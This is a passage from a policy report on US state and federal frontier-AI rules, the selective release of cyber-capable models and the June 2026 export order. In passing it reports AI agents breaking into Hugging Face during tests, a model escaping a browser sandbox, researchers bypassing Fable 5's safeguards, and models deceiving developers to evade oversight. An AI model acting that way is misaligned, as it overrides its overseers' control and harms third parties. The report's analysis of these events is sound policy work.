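Congress could pre-empt all three laws by overriding them with a federal one, but it has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to attach a ban to a defence bill, but in December the House majority leader said the bill "wasn't the best place" for one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

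That same month, President Trump issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but federal pressure may have an effect without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A Utah bill with the same compute and revenue triggers as the three state laws died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

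The main proposal in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. All three state laws cover risk transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois's also requires outside audits.

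The outlook for the state laws has improved since October. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and let states keep stricter ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text had not appeared by the end of the month. If Congress adopts this approach, someone will have to decide which state rules count as stricter.

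The details of the proposed federal law are still in dispute. At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, criticised its three-year pre-emption clause. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrode the three state laws.

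### What should trigger a rule

Lawmakers can use several kinds of trigger to decide who must follow a rule. A model-based trigger depends on a property of the model, usually its training computation. A use-based trigger depends on how someone uses a model, such as to choose whom to hire. An entity-based trigger depends on a property of the company, such as its revenue or research spending. The three state laws use a model-based trigger first and then an entity-based one.

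Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the main trigger for regulation should be the company. Their sample rule would apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

One argument against compute thresholds is that training computation is a poor guide to what models can do when they perform better with longer to reason. OpenAI released one such model, o1, in September 2024. A much smaller version, o1-mini, did better at mathematics and coding than many frontier models, yet almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Another argument is that falling hardware costs bring more and more ordinary models above the threshold.

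Training computation is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to produce training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning after release, the computation used to run it might count as training. SB 53 counts computation used for fine-tuning and other material changes to an earlier model, but its definition doesn't mention computation used to produce training data. States could set different counting rules, and a company could choose its accounting to stay just under the threshold.

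A rule could instead apply once a model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for one. It would also apply too late to help governments learn about risks before they become obvious.

Use-based rules spread the burden across many more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect access to jobs, loans and other services. As worded, the bill might have required a firm that advertised a vacancy on social media to assess the platform's algorithm, because the algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users are also badly placed to deal with the most severe risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its customers will probably be unable to detect this.

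Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A change in how a bank works can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A drug stays much the same after approval, so regulators can assess it as a product. The largest AI companies also change more slowly than their models, so lawmakers would have to update an entity-based trigger less often.

The choice matters a lot when a company combines several smaller models. Suppose a company trains eight specialised models from scratch, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP for each and 4 × 10^26 FLOP in total. It connects them into a system that is better at attacking networks than any single frontier model. Last year the company had revenue of $2 billion and spent $1.5 billion on AI research and development.

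| Trigger | The company's figures | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A model above 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP for each model | No |
| The states' combined test: a model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | 5 × 10^25 FLOP and $2 billion | No |
| Revenue above $500 million | $2 billion | Yes |
| AI research and development above $1 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes |

A revenue test alone would also apply to a supermarket chain, so a lawmaker would have to limit it to companies that develop AI. A spending test already includes that limit, and it would also cover a well-funded start-up that trains powerful models but has little revenue.

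The state laws would still cover the company if it had built the models from a large enough shared base. For example, if the base took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and further training took 2 × 10^25 for each model, each would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and count as a frontier model. A regulator might also argue that the connected system is a single model, since California and New York define a model as a type of "system". But neither law requires adding up the computation used for parts that a company trained separately.

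The gap also affects companies that the laws already cover. The framework and the release reports only have to address frontier models, so a large developer can leave out a smaller model even if it is unusually good at cyber attacks.

### Small firms and developers abroad

A company could try to avoid entity-based rules by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. The state laws address this by counting affiliates' revenue.

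A small firm with a dangerous model is a harder problem. If it trains a model above 10^26 FLOP but earns less than $500 million, it must report critical incidents and publish basic information about the model, such as its intended uses, but it doesn't have to publish a framework. The clauses that set the main fines refer only to large developers, so there is little penalty for breaking even these lighter duties.

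These laws would usually not cover a firm that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model. Under the Californian and New York definitions, a frontier developer must itself have used, or plan to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. A downstream developer could therefore remove a powerful model's safeguards with a small amount of extra training without becoming a frontier developer.

California's legislature recognised part of the problem in its SB 53 findings, where it acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. With open-weight models only four to seven months behind the leaders in mid-2026, this may happen soon.

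Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread this widely. Strict limits on possessing and using models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and would keep special rules for the leading companies because new dangers are likely to appear there first.

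State laws are hard to enforce against developers abroad. New York's law applies to any frontier model that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. On paper, that includes a foreign company selling hosted access to customers in New York, and perhaps a foreign open-weight model running on a computer there. But a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no office or property in the United States. The EU and a draft Chinese AI law also use compute thresholds (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*), but American states cannot enforce those rules.

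### Theft of weights and use inside the company

Some risks arise before there is a customer to check or a product to inspect. Someone who steals a model's weights bypasses any controls on sales and can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Only the developer and any cloud company that stores the weights can prevent the theft.

RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security for model weights. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic professional attackers, and SL3 criminal gangs and insiders. SL4 is meant to withstand ordinary operations by the leading state hackers, and SL5 their highest-priority operations.

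Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached SL3. Developers may have improved since then, but the state laws do not require them to disclose which level they meet. Developers must describe in a framework how they secure their weights, but outsiders may still be unable to compare one company with another.

The duty to report theft is narrower still, because all three laws count stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A rival state could copy a model and use it quietly for months without the developer having to report the theft. That is a serious gap in laws meant to give governments early warning, because the capability spreads as soon as someone copies the weights. The frameworks also do not have to explain how a company protects secret training methods, which a thief could use to train a similar model.

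Models can also do harm when only their developer is using them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

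A rule that applies only once a model is released would miss such events. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that some of the most serious future risks may come from internal use, which policies focused on deployment fail to address. They also warn that developers who find dangerous biological abilities in an unreleased model may hesitate to tell the government if nothing compels them to.

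The state laws partly fill this gap. A large developer's framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York requires its regulator to agree to any change.

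The laws are less certain to require incident reports. If a model breaks into another company's network but causes no injury or catastrophic damage, the developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get round the developer's controls. The deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and must not have occurred in a test designed to provoke it. A developer might therefore not have to report a damaging break-in, even though a regulator would learn a good deal from it about how well the developer controls its models.

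### How far the laws slow the spread of capability

The three laws have little direct effect on diffusion. None requires a licence to release a model or a check on who buys access. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, so a developer must publish its transparency report before or when it releases them. It can then let anyone download the model.

The laws could slow diffusion indirectly by making theft harder, if the duty to describe security practices leads companies to improve them. A developer could also be fined if it breaks a commitment in its own framework to withhold models above a certain level of risk. For a company competing closely with others, however, a fine of $1 million may cost less than a delay, and revising the framework costs even less.

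For the same reason, the laws place little burden on ordinary users. Hospitals and small businesses can keep using the models they want, and New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warns that differing state requirements are especially expensive for small businesses. His argument applies more strongly to a mixture of online safety and consumer laws than to three similar laws whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

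The laws are better suited to dealing with accidents inside a developer than with rival states or criminals, because they give officials information about models that outsiders cannot yet test. Much of that information will stay confidential. California is due to start producing annual anonymised reports on critical incidents on 1 January 2027, and New York a year later.

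## Selective release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

None of the three state laws requires a licence to release a frontier model, so the developer usually decides whether to hold one back. In 2026 two developers limited access to models that were unusually good at breaking into computers. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but reserved the model's most advanced cyber capabilities for approved users.

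A model that can find a security flaw can help someone fix it or exploit it. Both companies reasoned that if defenders get the model before attackers have an equivalent, the defenders can repair their software first. Because the companies offer only hosted access to these models, they can also cut off anyone who misuses them.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme to let defenders use it. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

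Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, examine finished programs without the source code, and run penetration tests (authorised attacks meant to expose weaknesses). It offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

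On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

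Later that month, a US government order interrupted access to a newer version, Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for some American organisations on 26 June, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to the May update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

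Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows how far repairs to the serious flaws had progressed.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported the flaw and rated it serious | 6,202 |
| Outside security firms or Anthropic reviewed the report | 1,752 |
| The reviewers agreed that the flaw was real and serious | 1,094 |
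| Anthropic told the software's maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 75 |

The reviewers judged that about 91 per cent of the reports they checked described real flaws, and 62 per cent described real and serious ones. If the 62 per cent rate holds for the unchecked reports, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The 530 reports sent to maintainers include some that nobody had reviewed, because some maintainers asked to receive reports directly.

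Only 14 per cent of the reported flaws had a patch. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But Anthropic also acknowledged that maintainers, often volunteers, were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Much larger totals followed in October. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scans had found another 5,500 by October, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). More than 33,000 of them were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* counts just over 9,300 patches, or about seven for every 100 flaws found.

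That ratio is rough. The partner figures come from only 33 reports, and the organisations classified their findings differently, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. All of these figures come from Anthropic and its partners. They count flaws, and nobody knows how many of those an attacker would otherwise have found and used.

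### Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI assesses severe risks under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find zero-day flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the first model to receive this rating. In one expert-led test, Astra broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

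OpenAI trained the public version of Astra to refuse harmful requests, such as help with exploiting unknown flaws in critical systems or attacking a protected target from start to finish. When testers tried to get round these restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 got past the model's training, but the share of real attacks that succeed may be lower because OpenAI also uses separate filters and looks for misuse afterwards. For users OpenAI considers high-risk, Astra refuses a wider range of requests that could serve either attack or defence, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

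Approved defenders can use OpenAI's models with fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak, which the company divided into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red differ most on offensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, with the normal filters and 2 per cent under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent under Red. A defender who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable may therefore get little help from Blue.

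OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber skills and planned to extend access to Daybreak Blue later. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them.

Anthropic moved towards a similar arrangement. In June it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with cyber restrictions strict enough that they would also block some legitimate security work, and limited Mythos 5 to selected users. On 6 October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered vetted security teams looser restrictions on other Claude models. The combined programme has three tiers.

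| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users each | Authorised test attacks and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users each | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and flight control |
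| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, reviewing code, responding to incidents |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Advanced research on flaws, testing exploits |

Anthropic tested its access tiers on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. For users without approval, the filters blocked Claude Opus 5.5 at the first prompt in all 50 attempts. Under Defense Access, the filters were triggered in 46 attempts and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, the filters blocked nothing and the model completed 34 attempts, about the same success rate as with no safeguards. The tiers clearly separate different kinds of work, but the test is weak evidence of how well the filters would work against a user who disguises an attack.

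### What the developer can withdraw

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets the company narrow or end a user's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. To detect such activity, Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data. It also checks applicants' identities and bans some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

Cutting off a user does not undo what the user has already learned. An exploit still works after its author loses access, and a description of an unpatched flaw is useful to anyone who steals it.

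Every additional user also gives an intruder another account to steal. Anthropic therefore requires multi-factor authentication and makes organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will stop accepting long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key since 1 September. These rules reduce the risk from wider access but add work for the small teams it is supposed to help.

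### How long the lead lasted

Two UK AISI results suggest that Anthropic's lead over rival developers was short. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On 30 April, UK AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 also scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on UK AISI's expert-level tasks, with 71.4 per cent against 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

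Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available. By that comparison, a model equally good at finding vulnerabilities was on public sale about three weeks after Anthropic announced that it would withhold its own. Defenders had a somewhat longer head start, because many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

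Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent for Mythos Preview and from 3 to 56 per cent for GPT-5.5. The results are consistent with equal ability and with one model being several times more likely to succeed than the other. They are also weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-protected companies, because the simulated network had no active defences.

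Breaking into a simulated network also differs from finding unknown flaws in real software, the main work of Glasswing. In May, Mythos Preview ranked first on two academic tests of exploit writing, according to Anthropic, which had supported the development of both. That month, a newer version of Mythos completed Cooling Tower, UK AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, The Decoder reported. No other model, including GPT-5.5, had completed it.

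OpenAI first rated one of its own models Critical in September, five months after Anthropic described Mythos Preview as finding and exploiting zero-day flaws largely unaided. The companies applied different standards, so this comparison is rough too. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI probably lasted between a few weeks and five months, depending on the skill.

Protection against criminals depends more on how long attackers had to wait before they could download a comparable model. The open-weight model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, in July, three months after Mythos Preview. Its much weaker results on browser software suggest that the lag was longer for harder work.

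Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a few weeks may have been enough for large software makers such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, which can quickly patch their own code. The open-source figures show that volunteers needed more time. Leicht and Phillips-Robins doubt that the approach would work as well for biological threats, because defenders would need years to develop vaccines and build stockpiles.

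Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI cites their argument that GPT-5.5 was about as capable on a range of cyber tests, yet its release did not cause a catastrophe. A few weeks without a catastrophe count against the most alarming predictions, but they are weak evidence that withholding Mythos Preview was unnecessary, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards, defenders had begun patching, and criminals may take months to change how they work.

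### Who chooses the defenders

Selective release lets private AI developers decide whose systems get early protection. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The developers also have a commercial interest in the choice. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

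Anthropic replies that its partners maintain software that billions of people use, so fixing it also protects people outside the programme. It has suggested that an independent body could eventually take over such projects. For now, Anthropic shares some decisions with the US government, which helps to review applicants for Specialized Access. That adds some public oversight, but an electricity company abroad may not consider US officials any more neutral than a US firm. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also cite reports that the White House stalled a wider release of Mythos, partly because of a shortage of computing power.

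Few foreign or small defenders were included at the start, and all 11 outside launch partners are based in the United States. Under the rules Anthropic introduced in October, individuals can apply only for the lowest of its three tiers. To qualify for Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential needs at least two certified testers and evidence of recent work. High demand has pushed reviews beyond their two-week target.

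Both developers accept that many more defenders need access. Anthropic has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools, and that it is working to provide them safely. In August it widened access to Mythos 5 through security companies and created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

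OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities and community banks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. The programme starts in the United States, with partner countries to follow. A week after making the commitment, OpenAI promised every verified government entity half-price access to Daybreak Blue. Training may help small defenders as much as the discounts do, because a utility with one security employee can't repair hundreds of flaws even if a model finds them.

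Caution also hurts defenders who have not yet been approved, and even approval within days is of little use to a company already under attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of these defenders faced high refusal rates from leading models in August. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that staff at Hugging Face could not use frontier models while responding to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*.

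### When rivals do not hold back

Restraint by one developer delays attackers only until a comparable model is available elsewhere with weaker safeguards. A rival doesn't have to aim for cyber skills, because they increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision, according to UK AISI findings reported by The Decoder. Schneier also cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well as Mythos Preview when its user gave it more guidance.

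Anthropic does not dispute this. It predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. It argues that defenders should use the time they have. OpenAI draws the same conclusion and favors giving the tools to as many trusted defenders as possible before attackers have them.

OpenAI's limits on Astra suggest that competing developers can adopt similar restraints without a legal requirement. However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can stop a third developer from releasing an equally capable model without restrictions. A customer whom both companies had refused could use that model instead.

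## The June 2026 US order on access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic and OpenAI had been deciding who could use their strongest cyber models. In June 2026 the US government overrode Anthropic's decision on two of them, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. Fable 5 returned after 19 days.

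### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic launched both models on 9 June, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners in Project Glasswing. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Within days, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round them.

The White House and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the White House had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable 5, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined. Sacks described the danger in terms of a working "cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was narrow and that other public models could do the same work. In launch week, UK AISI's testers had reported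 progress towards a more general way round the safeguards, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), so Anthropic's confidence in the safeguards was open to question.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence to supply either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he gave no reason for the restrictions. The restrictions applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models that evening.

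Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials three days later, and the two sides then talked daily. Access returned in stages.

| From | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | The approved US organisations, with talks on other partners continuing |

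The letter of 26 June listed the approved organisations in an annex and let their foreign employees use Mythos 5. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

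In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious ways round the safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. A new filter blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

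These conditions are safety commitments that apply to every user, regardless of nationality. The government obtained them by using a rule about foreigners as leverage.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI faced similar limits without a formal order. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

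OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June with about 20 companies. The government had approved each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), although OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. The company had expected to stagger the release, but not to have the government approve individual customers. It called the limits a short-term step and objected that they kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

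Government scientists at CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. An anonymous source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted." According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), the official cited an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory federal licensing of model releases.

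An informal request can be settled faster than a formal order, and a company can accept it without admitting that the government has the power to force compliance. But it gives excluded customers very little to challenge in court. Such a request is also hard to call wholly voluntary when a competitor has just lost two models to an export order.

### Whether an answer is an export

The legal dispute is about what, if anything, Anthropic exports when a foreigner uses Claude. American export rules mostly work through published lists of controlled items, but Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and can be confidential. The Bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced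 chips to China.

Lutnick's letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order covered foreigners from every country and did not identify any military-intelligence use the models made possible. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

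Either way, the government has to show that there is an export to license. An export usually means sending a controlled item out of the country. American law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, a California company that gives controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa has made a deemed export to India. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons.

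A hosted model does not fit this rule neatly, because its weights stay on the provider's servers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things the government might be trying to control.

| What the government would control | Who would need a licence to receive it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can obtain the weights | Ordinary users never receive them |
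| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive such answers | The letter named two models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | An answer may not release the model's technology |

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that ordinary use is probably not a release. In 2016 the Bureau explained that a technology has to be revealed to someone before they have received it. Being able to obtain it is not enough, and even seeing an item briefly may not be. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and using a hosted model is much like using any other cloud service.

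The government might reply that access amounts to a release because a foreign company can use a model's answers to train a copy. The essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which it can run. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source from the object code, though slowly and with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule leaves out object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model should not make each of its answers a controlled release.

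Rozenshtein suggests a different theory the government could use. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyber attacks. A model's answer that explains how to build such a tool might therefore count as technology. This theory avoids the argument over release, because the user plainly receives the answer.

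The theory fits the government's fear of misuse better, but it supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued, because most answers from Fable 5 have nothing to do with controlled items. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to argue that the safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers, the factual point on which it and Anthropic disagreed. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter did not name any controlled items that the answers might help with, and that answers nobody has yet requested are only potential technology.

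A bill in Congress also suggests that existing law may not cover ordinary use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein thinks the House saw a need for it because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. A court would not have to conclude from the bill that existing law leaves such use out, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

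Other laws are not an easy substitute. Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025, would have created a control category for model weights, but controlling weights alone would not have covered ordinary users.

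One customer, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because the shutdown had cut off its developers in Canada. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export law and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion dropped its claims after the government lifted the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The suit ended without a ruling on whether access to a hosted model is an export, and the government could use the same theory again.

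### What the shutdown could and could not do

The order was a very effective way to turn off a model. A single letter to Anthropic ended all customer access within hours, including access through the cloud companies that resell Claude. When the government reversed its decision, Anthropic could also restore the models centrally.

But the order could not separate its targets from other users. The rule it cited concerned hostile military-intelligence services. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. The shutdown also cut off Americans and hospitals in allied countries.

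The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, so blocking connections from abroad would not have satisfied it. Anthropic would have had to check each user's citizenship or residence status, and it had no system ready for this. With several weeks' notice, it might have checked at least its business customers. The arrangement of 26 June avoided the problem by approving whole organisations, whatever the nationality of their staff. That is a more practical way to control hosted access, although it excludes everyone outside an approved organisation.

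A perfect nationality check would not have dealt with the reported danger either. The letter did not require a licence for Americans in the United States, and an American criminal who got round Fable 5's safeguards could do as much damage as a foreign one. A ban on foreign users makes sense as a way to keep the model's general abilities from a rival state, but it is a poor remedy for a weakness in a safeguard that anyone might exploit.

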